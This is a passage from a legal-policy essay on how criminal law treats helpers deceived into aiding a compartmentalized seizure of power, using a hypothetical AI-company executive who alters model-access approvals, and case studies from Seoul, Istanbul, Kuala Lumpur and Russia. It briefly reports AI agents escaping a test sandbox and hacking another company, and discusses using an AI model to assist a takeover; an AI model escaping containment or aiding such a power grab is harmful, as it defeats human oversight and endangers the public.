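Husak and Callender prefer a new, lesser offence that would punish willfully ignorant people for failing to take reasonable steps to learn the facts. Its advantage is that it describes what the person did wrong. A silent engineer who had good reason to suspect a plot, and stayed ignorant to keep a defence, would be guilty of not asking rather than of helping to seize power.

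The offence would apply even if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. Suppose that in one year 500 employees each have good reason to suspect that a request is criminal, stay ignorant to protect themselves, and carry it out, but only one of the requests serves a plot. A law against recklessly assisting a plot could convict at most one of them, whereas the proposed offence could in theory convict all 500. Husak and Callender admit, however, that prosecutors would find the offence very difficult to prove when there was no underlying crime. Because it would require a self-protective motive, the offence would exclude people who were merely busy, trusting or incurious.

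In the Heritage Foundation report *The Supreme Court’s Willful Blindness Doctrine Opens the Door*, Walsh (2011) warns against duties of this kind. He argues that prosecutors already use willful blindness to impose a duty to inquire that the statutes do not contain, and that this can send honest people to prison who had no idea they were breaking the law. A new statute would answer the complaint that Congress never imposed the duty, but honest employees would still be at risk because they would have to guess how many questions a jury might later consider reasonable.

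Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the duty to people whose jobs already include checking, such as those who control access to a powerful model or approve very large purchases of computing capacity. The duty might then cover the engineer, but it would not cover a contractor who installs the servers. The law would still have to specify whom the engineer should ask, because if asking the executive were enough, the executive could repeat the cover purpose and the engineer would have complied.

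## If the helpers are innocent, who answers for the crime?

Suppose the executive's cover stories are so convincing that the engineer, the lawyer and the manager suspect nothing. None of them is guilty of helping with the plot, and the willful blindness doctrine does not apply to them. The executive can still be guilty. Lawyers call a person without a guilty mind whom someone else uses to commit a crime an innocent agent, and courts treat the agent's acts as those of the person who used them.

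### Crimes committed through innocent people

The federal version of this rule is section 2(b) of Title 18, in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011). Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable if the act would be a federal crime when performed directly by them or someone else. A similar rule in section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*, covers a person who has the mental state the offence requires and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the conduct. Hawaii adopted the Code's rule, and the official commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another* explains that it combines the defendant's state of mind with the other person's conduct. Neither alone would be enough for a conviction.

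Judge Seymour's opinion in *United States v. McGee* (2002) shows how this works. Ramona Hampton was about to take a bus from California to Washington, D.C., and Malcom McGee insisted on driving her to the station. He told her to leave her luggage in the car while they bought the ticket. When she came back, her bag was locked and noticeably heavier. She asked what was in it, and McGee told her she did not want to know. In Tulsa, she got off the bus because a smell from the bag was making her ill. A police officer searched the bag with her consent and found the drug PCP.

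McGee argued that he could not be guilty of causing Hampton to possess PCP with intent to distribute it, because she had not known about the drug and so had no such intent. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument, quoting an earlier ruling: "The innocence of the agent does not diminish the principal's guilt." It upheld his conviction on that charge, for which the trial judge had sentenced him to life in prison.

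Hampton may not have been entirely innocent, since she carried a locked bag across several states after hearing what amounted to a warning. But the court treated her as innocent, and McGee's liability under section 2(b) would have been the same if she had been willfully blind, so a prosecutor who can prove what the leader knew does not need to work out what each helper suspected.

To apply section 2(b) to the AI company, a prosecutor would ask whether each task would have been a crime if the executive had done it personally. Leasing computers for a group that the executive knows is about to kidnap members of Congress would probably be material support, so the executive could be guilty of it for having the manager lease them. The lawyer's memo might also count as material support if the executive commissioned it as expert advice for the kidnappers. The change to the approval list is less clearly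 a crime. If the board had barred the executive from changing the list, using the engineer to do it might be unauthorized computer access, but if the executive had full authority over the list, the change is probably not a computer crime, whoever makes it.

The innocent agent rule does not make lawful preparation a crime. A leader who has told nobody the truth has not conspired with anyone. Congress has never passed a general law against attempts, so an attempt is a federal crime only if a particular statute covers it. The material support and computer access statutes cover attempts, but the rebellion statute does not. Compartmentalization can therefore give a lone leader some protection too if investigators discover the plot early.

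### Why this deters so little

Once the plot has gone far enough to be a crime, compartmentalization leaves most of the liability with the leader, who has the least reason to fear it. In the earlier example with a 90 percent chance of success, helpers who understood the plan expected to lose more than they gained, so all three would refuse and the executive would have to find other people. If the executive deceives them, only the executive weighs the expected loss of 10 against an expected gain of 900.

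On those figures, the punishment would have to be ninety times worse to change the executive's mind, and treason already carries the death penalty. With the punishment still at 100, the executive would give up only if the chance of success fell below about 9 percent. Real leaders may be less confident or fear prison more than the executive in this example, but the figures show why convicting the leader is a poor substitute for deterring the helpers, even though it is fairer than convicting people who knew nothing.

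Innocent helpers make a failed plot easier to prosecute. Hampton agreed to cooperate after the search and made seven recorded phone calls to McGee. McGee came to collect what he believed was the PCP and was arrested soon afterwards. An engineer who learns what the access change was for has similarly little reason to protect the executive.

### Can a company know what no employee knows?

If the executive is guilty, the company might be too. Under federal law, a corporation is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the corporation's benefit. The company's lawyers would argue that the executive wanted power for personal reasons. If the leader is instead a government official who orders all three tasks from the company as a customer, no employee has a guilty mind, and prosecutors would have to argue that the company knew more than any of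 its staff did.

This idea is called collective knowledge, and its best-known source is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to a Boston branch and handed a teller between two and four cheques at once. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but the total was more, and the teller gave him all of it in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

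The trial judge told jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers. The bank complained that the instruction allowed jurors to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the convictions, calling the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing their operations into smaller parts.

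The opinion is less of a threat to compartmentalized plans than this language suggests, because the prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the law willfully. For proof of willfulness, the court relied partly on a teller's testimony that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer." The court also thought jurors could find "flagrant indifference" in the staff's failure to ask about a customer they suspected of being a bookmaker. A company whose employees noticed nothing unusual would be much harder to convict.

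In any case, adding up what the helpers know may not reveal the plot. At the bank, the missing fact was a legal rule, and employees could each know a piece of it. At the AI company, the engineer knows about a new approval list, the lawyer about a memo on emergency powers, and the manager about a lease. Someone who saw all three might suspect a takeover, but none of the helpers knows the official's purpose. Courts applying the doctrine pool employees' knowledge but do not assume that anyone has drawn the right conclusion from it.

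Later courts have been wary of collective knowledge. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a contractor was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government, and won a judgment of about $6.5 million. The trial judge had told jurors to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information".

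The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial on the fraud claims because the instruction let jurors find fraud by combining "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", even if no single employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work. It distinguished *Bank of New England* partly because the guilty intent in that case had depended on particular employees. But it added that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning the truth, a plaintiff might be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, both of which count as knowledge under the False Claims Act. This would help a prosecutor less after a seizure of power, because most of the serious crimes involved don't define knowledge this broadly.

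Lawyers disagree about how much of the doctrine survives. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, describes it as widely adopted but sparingly used. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that courts may add up what employees know but have generally refused to create a criminal intent that no employee had. In a case against the utility company Pacific Gas and Electric, prosecutors told a grand jury that it could consider all the employees' actions together. A judge let the indictment stand in 2015, but the trial jurors were told that they could find a willful violation only if a particular employee had acted willfully.

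The Justice Department is also less interested in such cases than it was. In June 2025, a senior department official wanted prosecutors to focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories." Nyquist and colleagues still warn companies against appearing to take advantage of internal silos, because prosecutors may treat deliberate separation as misconduct in itself. That possibility is the most useful part of the doctrine against a compartmentalized plot, but it requires proof that someone at the company set up the silos for a bad reason, and in the example the official divided the work.

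### Rules that do not require the accused to know

Legislators can avoid the problem by making people or companies responsible for preventing harm. The table compares three existing rules and one proposal.

| Rule | What a prosecutor must prove | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer (United States) | The officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not | The officer was powerless to do so |
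| Failure to prevent fraud (England) | Someone acting for a large organisation committed fraud, intending to benefit it | Reasonable prevention procedures |
| Senior-manager rule (England) | A senior manager committed any offence while acting within their authority | None based on precautions |
| Proposed AI offence | The company's AI system caused serious harm | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |

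The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern form of the responsible corporate officer rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats and mice in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". A jury convicted him under the federal food and drug law, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three, holding that the law gave executives a duty to prevent violations as well as to correct them. Justice Stewart, dissenting, objected that the jury instructions amounted to telling jurors to convict Park if they thought he was guilty.

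A similar rule for access to powerful AI models would make it hard for the company's head of security to avoid liability by pointing to a convincing cover story. *Park* excuses an officer who could not have prevented the violation, which is different from one who could have checked the approval list but saw no reason to. However, the rule applies mainly to minor offences against public health. The maximum sentence for a first offence under Park's statute was a year in prison. In a later case, two egg company officers received three months each after a salmonella outbreak, and Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari* calls such prosecutions relatively rare. They may become rarer because an executive order now treats regulatory crimes that require no bad intent as "generally disfavored", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Fights Overcriminalization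 in Federal Regulations* (2025). Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) expects the order to matter particularly for the food and drug offences.

English law has moved in the other direction. To convict a company, prosecutors used to have to show that its "directing mind and will", usually a board member, had committed the crime. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how Parliament got round this by making it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery (2010), the facilitation of tax evasion (2017) and fraud (2023). None of these offences covers a seizure of power as such, but they could apply to part of a plot, for example if an employee bribed an official.

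Section 250 of the 2026 Act is much broader. Since June 29, 2026, if a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the organisation commits it too. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that the manager need not have had permission to commit a crime, as long as the act was of a type someone in that job would normally carry out. The company is liable even if it did not stand to benefit, which removes an argument the AI company could use in the United States.

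The section works well with the innocent agent rule, which English law also has. If the executive commits a crime through the engineer, the executive's guilt becomes the company's, even though the engineer knew nothing. But the section still requires one guilty senior manager. If an outside official deceived everyone at the company, the company has committed no crime under section 250.

The proposal in the table would not require a guilty person. Slabe (2026) made it in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, in response to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A human who did this would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person. Under the proposal, a company that developed and deployed an AI system, even only for internal use, would be guilty if the system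 caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system like an employee. Slabe objects that courts would then have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour, and that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

Slabe's offence would suit a compartmentalized plot better than the existing rules, because the precautions it requires must also cover an AI system that "materially" assists harm. If the executive used the company's model to help seize power, the company would have to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent it. Letting two people close to the executive approve all access would be hard to defend. But the offence depends on harm, so prosecutors could not use it against a plot they discovered before the model had hurt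 anyone.

### Would a fine deter the plotters?

A company cannot go to prison, so the usual punishment is a fine. In *Bank of New England*, the bank faced fines of up to $500,000 for each of 31 felonies, or $15.5 million in total, and paid far less. Even a much larger fine would do little to deter a group that expects to take over a country. If the executive owns a tenth of the company and puts the chance of failure at 10 percent, a $1 billion fine amounts to an expected personal loss of $10 million. If the plot succeeds, the new government is more likely to give the company contracts than to prosecute it.

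A fine is more likely to influence directors and investors who know nothing about the plot. Like the helpers, they have little to gain from the plot and something to lose, but they can change how the company works. They could insist, for instance, that people who do not report to the executive approve any change to the access list. A defence for companies with reasonable procedures gives them a direct reason to do this. Section 250 gives them a weaker reason, because under it good procedures only help persuade prosecutors that a case is not in the public interest.

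Section 250 might discourage companies from reporting crimes they discover. For fraud and bribery, English prosecutors can offer a deferred prosecution agreement, which typically lets a company avoid trial by paying a penalty and reforming itself. Slaughter and May point out that Parliament did not extend these agreements to most of the newly covered offences. Directors who reported a plot could therefore put their own company at risk of trial. That risk may be small in practice. According to Osborne Clarke, prosecutors had brought no cases under the section's narrower predecessor, which came into force in December 2023.

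Slabe notes that, besides a fine, a conviction can lead to an order withdrawing a model, or to probation under which the company must build a compliance programme and accept supervision. Such orders could stop a second attempt after a failed one. They might also prevent a first attempt, if a court convicted the company of a smaller offence while the executive was still preparing.

Corporate liability is least useful against an executive coup, because the leader appoints the prosecutors. In 2025 the Justice Department moved away from the collective knowledge doctrine through speeches and internal guidelines, without any new law. A head of state could just as easily tell the department not to prosecute a contractor that helped with the coup.

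## What happened to deceived helpers in coups and covert operations?

In four operations since 2016, people who had carried out part of a plan said they had been misled about it. Two of the operations were attempts to seize power, in Turkey and South Korea. The other two, an assassination at a Malaysian airport and a Ukrainian drone strike inside Russia, depended on keeping helpers ignorant until the last moment.

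### South Korea: soldiers sent to parliament

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration. Yoon complied before dawn.

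The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had worked out a detailed plan with Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence commander. Some special forces soldiers later said their commanders had told them that day to prepare for an emergency involving North Korea. This cover story was believable, and a court has found that Yoon tried to create such an emergency. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), he approved drone flights into North Korea meant to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court cut his sentence for this from 30 years to 23. A soldier who prepared one of those drones could easily have thought it was for an ordinary military operation.

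By the time the soldiers reached the Assembly, the story about North Korea no longer explained what they were doing, because Yoon had publicly announced martial law and they could see which building they were entering. They broke windows to get in but mostly avoided force. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that a superior ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the Assembly's quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. However, some of the restraint may have come from their superiors, since the criminal court noted efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force.

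Knowing about martial law did not necessarily make the soldiers guilty of insurrection. Insurrection in Korean law requires a riot and a specific intent to overthrow constitutional bodies or use force to stop them from functioning, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026). The trial court refused to treat unlawful martial law as insurrection in itself, because doing so might deter presidents from commanding the army in a real emergency. The decisive act was sending troops to stop the Assembly from working.

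On February 19, 2026, the court convicted Yoon and five senior officials and acquitted two other men. The table draws on Just Security and on Financial News' *Kim Yong-hyun, Noh Sang-won and Others Sentenced to Prison* (2026).

| Defendant | What the court found | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Led the insurrection | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Encouraged the declaration and sent armed soldiers to the Assembly | 30 years |
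| Noh Sang-won, former intelligence commander | Planned the details with Kim and brought in intelligence personnel | 18 years |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Learned about the troops that day, then blocked lawmakers | 12 years |
| Kim Bong-sik, Seoul police chief | Learned about the troops that day, then blocked lawmakers | 10 years |
| Mok Hyun-tae, head of the Assembly's security guard | Kept lawmakers out on orders from above | 3 years |
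| Kim Yong-gun, retired colonel | No evidence that he joined Noh's plan | Acquitted |
| Yoon Seung-young, senior police official | Not shown to have cooperated, even if he knew of planned arrests | Acquitted |

The two police chiefs had no part in the long preparations, but they were still held responsible for what they did after learning the truth. Their position was like that of the accomplice in *Rosemond* who learns the truth in time to stop.

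The mental state the court required also matters for a divided plan. Financial News reports that the convicted officials were aware they were "at least conditionally" taking part in an effort to suspend the Assembly's functions. In Korean law, a person has conditional intent if they recognise that something may be true or may happen and accept it. This is easier to prove than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, because it requires neither a belief that the fact is highly probable nor a deliberate step to avoid learning it. A Korean court could therefore probably convict an official who strongly suspected the purpose of an order, asked nothing and obeyed, whereas some American courts would acquit.

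The two acquittals show that suspicion is not always enough to establish guilt. Just Security attributes them to a lack of evidence that the men recognised and agreed to the aim of subverting the constitutional order. Yoon Seung-young may even have known that military counterintelligence planned to arrest leading politicians, but that was not enough to convict him because prosecutors also had to show that he cooperated.

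None of the eight defendants was an ordinary soldier or police officer, so Judge Ji Gui-yeon was not deciding whether a private who guarded a door was guilty. According to an English-language report in Financial News, he asked what crime the countless military and police personnel could have committed, then said that those who carried out the martial law measures must face condemnation and legal responsibility. The two remarks are hard to reconcile. The court treated Yoon's involvement of so many others as an aggravating factor, so the judge may have been blaming Yoon for putting them in that position.

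Both sides appealed. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that special prosecutors again sought the death penalty for Yoon and that the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027. *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (Yoon Min-sik, 2026) describes the final hearing in November, in which five of the convicted men took part. Noh, who had helped plan the operation, said he had no regrets. Cho Ji-ho, who had learned about the troops only that day, said he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders.

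### Turkey: exercises and terrorist attacks

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military sent tanks into Ankara and Istanbul, blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus and bombed parliament. The plotters had planned to start in the early hours of the next morning. But that afternoon, an army pilot they had ordered to help abduct the intelligence chief went to the intelligence service and warned it. The plotters started hours early, while the streets were still busy.

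The pilot knew enough to raise the alarm. Many conscripts and cadets said they had known nothing, because their officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. Officers had brought some of the cadets to Istanbul by bus from an air force summer camp.

Either story would have been hard to believe by half past midnight. The prime minister had announced that part of the military was attempting a coup, the plotters had made a state television presenter read their declaration, and President Erdoğan had urged people into the streets in a video call to a news channel. Crowds surrounded the soldiers and argued with them. Some soldiers gave up quickly, but others held the main Bosphorus bridge until morning, and more than 30 people died there. After the soldiers on the bridge surrendered, a crowd killed Murat Tekin, an air force cadet.

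In July 2018, an Istanbul court gave life sentences to 72 of the 143 people on trial over the events on the bridge, and acquitted dozens. Courts in other trials also sentenced air force cadets to life. Turkey's top appeals court later overturned some of the cadets' convictions.

The verdicts are poor evidence of what the cadets knew. The government suspended more than 2,700 judges the day after the coup attempt, and a judge who acquitted a soldier risked looking sympathetic to the plotters. The cadets were also less free to act on the truth than the Korean police chiefs were. A cadet who realised on the bridge what was happening was surrounded by armed superiors and an angry crowd, and leaving may have seemed at least as dangerous as staying.

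### Kuala Lumpur: the prank

On February 13, 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank. By their account, men posing as producers had paid them to rehearse similar pranks on strangers. Four North Koreans whom the police suspected of organising the killing left Malaysia the same day.

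Prosecutors charged the women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. Security cameras had recorded both women hurrying to the washrooms after the attack, and the prosecution argued that they washed their hands because they knew the liquid was poisonous. Their lawyers said that anyone would wash off an oily liquid. Huong also came back to the airport two days later, which would be strange behaviour for someone who knew she had committed a murder there, and the police arrested her.

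In August 2018, the judge found enough evidence of a "well-planned conspiracy" to make both women present a defence. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without explaining why. Huong pleaded guilty the next month to causing hurt by dangerous means and left prison in May. Each had spent more than two years in custody.

No court decided whether the women believed the prank story, so the case does not establish that they were deceived. But Huong's plea produced roughly the result that the Model Penal Code gives someone who thought they were committing a lesser offence. Smearing oil on an unwilling stranger is a minor assault even when done for a video, though Huong admitted a more serious offence.

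### Russia: the lorry drivers

On June 1, 2025, more than 100 drones flew out of parked lorries and attacked four Russian airbases. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had damaged 41 aircraft, while NATO estimated that the drones destroyed 10 to 13. The drones had travelled under the roofs of prefabricated houses that Russian drivers were delivering from Chelyabinsk.

Families and a colleague described the job in Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025). Two of the five drivers, Mikhail Ryumin and Vasily Pytikov, heard about the work at a truck stop. Their employer, Artem Timofeev, paid them 50,000 roubles a month, about $600, to repair his second-hand lorries for two months before their first delivery. Ryumin's wife said the travel documents were in order. The colleague, who had hauled similar houses for almost eight years, said they were always sealed and that he would have taken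 the load too: "You're not going to start taking the walls apart, are you?"

One driver found the drones on the way when a roof shifted and exposed them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The driver called Timofeev, who was secretly coordinating the operation for the SBU. Charter 97's *Polygraph, Legend And Escape* (2025), drawing on the same report, adds that Timofeev pretended to know nothing while officials in Kyiv hurriedly invented the explanation that the houses were hunting cabins with drones for tracking animals. The driver sent back a photograph of the roof in place and carried on.

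At least one driver therefore knew that he was carrying drones, though apparently not what they were for. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that he deliberately avoided learning the truth, because he reported what he had seen and received an answer. He asked the person with the most reason to lie, and hidden drones should have worried anyone driving across Russia in wartime. But even if he had doubts, accepting a poor explanation is different from deliberately avoiding the truth. The call was a narrow escape for the organisers, because the driver had no idea there was a secret to keep and could just as easily have rung the police.

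The other drivers seem to have learned the truth when everyone else did. Ryumin was dozing in his cab when a bang woke him and he saw drones leaving his trailer. He rang his wife, who told him to call the police. People threw stones at the drones as they took off from Andrey Merkuryev's lorry, although Meduza's *Kyiv's patsies* (2025) says it is unclear whether Merkuryev was among them. Pytikov's lorry caught fire on a highway and exploded, killing him. A video shows a man entering the trailer with something red in his hand just before the blast. The colleague recognised him as Pytikov and wondered whether the red object was a fire extinguisher.

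The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested the four survivors, and investigators charged them with carrying out a terrorist attack as part of an organised group and with transporting explosives. Ryumin's state-appointed lawyer told his family that he faced between ten years and life. By August 2026 the case file ran to 90 volumes. According to Lenta.ru's *Атака дронов из фур на военные аэродромы РФ* (2026), investigators maintained that the drivers were natives of Ukraine and that the SBU had recruited them. But Mediazona had found leaked records showing that Merkuryev was born in Uzbekistan.

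The investigators' own theory also partly supported the drivers. Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine* (2026) reports that investigators alleged some of the men worked for Timofeev's business and that he had approached the others as an ordinary customer. A senior prosecutor, Anatoly Razinkin, refused to approve the indictment because there was no direct evidence of guilt and too little circumstantial evidence. On September 16, 2026, a Moscow court declined to extend the drivers' detention.

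The court did not acquit the men. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that their case has gone back to the investigators and that they must stay in Moscow and may not use the internet or speak to one another. Still, Russian courts very rarely acquit anyone, and the attack had humiliated the military, so the prosecutor's refusal is fairly strong evidence that the file contained little against them.

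### How long the deception had to last

The lorry drivers only had to stay deceived until they had parked near the airbases, and the two women until they had touched Kim's face. By the time the drivers and the women learned the truth, they had done their part, and Timofeev had already left for Kazakhstan.

Soldiers who seize a parliament or a bridge have to hold it, so the plotters in Seoul and Istanbul needed large numbers of people to keep obeying for hours after the operation became public. Neither cover purpose lasted that long. Some Turkish soldiers kept obeying anyway, perhaps because they were used to following orders, afraid of their officers, or unsure who would win. In Seoul, lawmakers were voting against martial law on live television, which made Yoon look much more likely to lose. Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers try to end up on the winning side, fits both nights,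 but so do simpler explanations, such as a reluctance to hurt unarmed people.

A leader whose cover story has been exposed can still tell helpers that the operation is lawful. Yoon still says that martial law was within his constitutional powers. This claim gives helpers less legal protection than a false story about an exercise, because a mistake about the law is usually no defence, although many countries make some allowance for soldiers who obey an order that is not obviously unlawful. Once the real purpose is public, helpers therefore risk punishment for what they do next, as the Korean police chiefs discovered, but that risk does little to deter them if the leader seems to have won.

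The AI company's helpers have more in common with the lorry drivers than with the soldiers. The engineer, the lawyer and the manager could finish their tasks weeks before anyone heard of a takeover, and the executive would not need them to believe the cover stories once the tasks were done. However, the executive would still need the new approval list and the leased computers. An engineer who learned the truth from the news could try to reverse the access change, unless it had also locked the engineer out.

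The cases also suggest that innocence protects helpers only slowly. The drivers were detained for more than fifteen months before prosecutors accepted that the evidence was too weak. In principle, the risk of a long detention gives people another reason to question an odd request, but it could not have influenced Ryumin, who had ordinary paperwork, a regular wage and a sealed house to deliver.

### Which cases become known

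Courts mostly examine coups that failed, and deception may be more likely to have broken down in those, so these four cases are not a random sample of operations that used deceived helpers. Suppose plotters deceive their helpers in 100 coups, and the deception holds in 50 and breaks down in the other 50. If 10 coups in the first group fail and 40 in the second do, the deception will have broken down in 40 of the 50 failed coups. Someone who studied only the trials would conclude that deception breaks down 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent.

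Plots that collapse early are also missing from the sample. If an employee asks an awkward question and the leader gives up, there may be nothing to report. This biases the sample the other way, because it hides cases where helpers saw through the cover purpose before anything happened.

Even in the known cases, it is hard to know what helpers believed. A cadet facing life in prison has an obvious reason to claim ignorance even if the claim is false. The drivers' claim is unusually well supported because the organisers confirmed it. President Zelensky said publicly that the drivers had not known what they were carrying, and participants later described the operation to journalists. Ukraine was proud of the attack and had reasons to publicise it, whereas a leader who had used the same methods to take over a country would have little reason to explain them.

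## How hard is it to hide a large plan from the people carrying it out?

Ukraine's attack on the airbases needed only five drivers, and one of them still found the drones. A leader who wants to take over a country needs far more helpers, any of whom might discover the plan. Dividing the work reduces what each helper can discover but makes the work harder to do well.

### What secrecy costs the plotters

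Katyal argues in *Conspiracy Theory* (2003) that the law encourages criminals to keep secrets from one another. Prosecutors offer lighter sentences to conspirators who give evidence against the others. The more a member knows, the better the deal, so everyone has a reason to tell the others as little as possible.

Katyal counts compartmentalization as a benefit of conspiracy law because it makes criminal groups less efficient. Specialists are hard to coordinate when one part of a group does not know what another is doing, and a problem may go unsolved because the person who could solve it never hears about it. Members who are left out also trust the group less. The leader can pay people to watch for disloyalty, but they need watching too, because they know enough to do serious damage if they cooperate with the authorities. The same is true of a manager between the leader and the junior helpers.

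Much of what Katyal writes about trust does not apply to the engineer, the lawyer and the manager at the AI company, because they have not joined a criminal group and have no reason to distrust one another. But their plan may lose more efficiency than a criminal group's would. An engineer who thinks the new approval list is routine may leave it until next month, or add a third approver in case the other two are on holiday. A manager who thinks the computers are for ordinary research may save money by leasing fewer. The executive can either explain why these details matter or insist on them without explaining, which looks odd.

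Katyal was writing about groups that commit crimes repeatedly, and drew much of the evidence from research on lawful organisations. A seizure of power only has to succeed once, so a slow and clumsy group may be good enough. Other scholars doubt the theory more generally. *Requiring Proof of Conspiratorial Dangerousness* objects that Katyal considers only criminal conspiracies rather than groups in general, and *Abolish Conspiracy* criticises the claim that conspiracy law deters criminal groups and hastens their break-up.

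### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best evidence that a very large group can work on something without knowing what it is. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. In 1945 *Life* magazine estimated that no more than a few dozen people had known the project's full meaning, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operators watched dials and adjusted controls for months without knowing that they were enriching uranium. Most found out when the rest of the world did, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

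Keeping workers ignorant of a plan's purpose can slow the work. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, recalled a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman credited their new interest in the work, though they also had nine months of practice by then.

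The secret was much less safe among people who understood it. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and Hall described the plutonium bomb in detail. Soviet intelligence therefore knew about the bomb well before Harry Truman, who got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. If about a thousand people knew that the project involved atoms, three spies in roughly three years is one per thousand informed people per year. That rate excludes any spies who remain unknown. American codebreakers found much of the evidence of spying only after the war, in old Soviet telegrams.

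Truman had come close to finding out in 1943, when he led a Senate committee that investigated waste in war spending. The committee began asking about the project's enormous factories, but Truman ended the inquiry when the Secretary of War asked him to. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

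Both men kept quiet because they trusted the government and the country was at war. The workers at Oak Ridge knew they were doing secret war work, and patriotism and the threat of prison gave anyone who guessed the rest reason to say nothing. The press cooperated with official censors. A company executive planning a coup could count on very little of this, because an engineer who guessed the truth would have good reasons to talk. A president planning a coup would be better placed, since a president can classify the work and tell people that national security depends on their silence.

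### Secret projects at technology companies

In 2017 Google began work on Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results the Chinese government disliked. Only a few hundred of the company's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it. In August 2018 The Intercept published details from a source who had moral objections to the project. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Jack Poulson, a Google scientist who worked on search but had not known about Dragonfly before the report, asked a senior manager whether his work would contribute to it, and soon resigned. Google said in 2019 that it had ended the project.

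Clarifai, a New York company that makes image-recognition software, had a small team working apart from other staff on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. News reports made the contract public in 2018, and some employees questioned whether the work was ethical. The founder, Matt Zeiler, replied that it would save lives. When employees later asked in an open letter whether their technology would end up in autonomous weapons, Zeiler told a company meeting that it would one day contribute to them. He could answer honestly because the work was lawful, but the executive would have to lie again if asked the same question.

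Companies have since become more secretive about AI, largely because they fear that rivals and foreign governments will steal it. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on a practice at OpenAI called "information tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI tightened its controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more closely, and it sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January.

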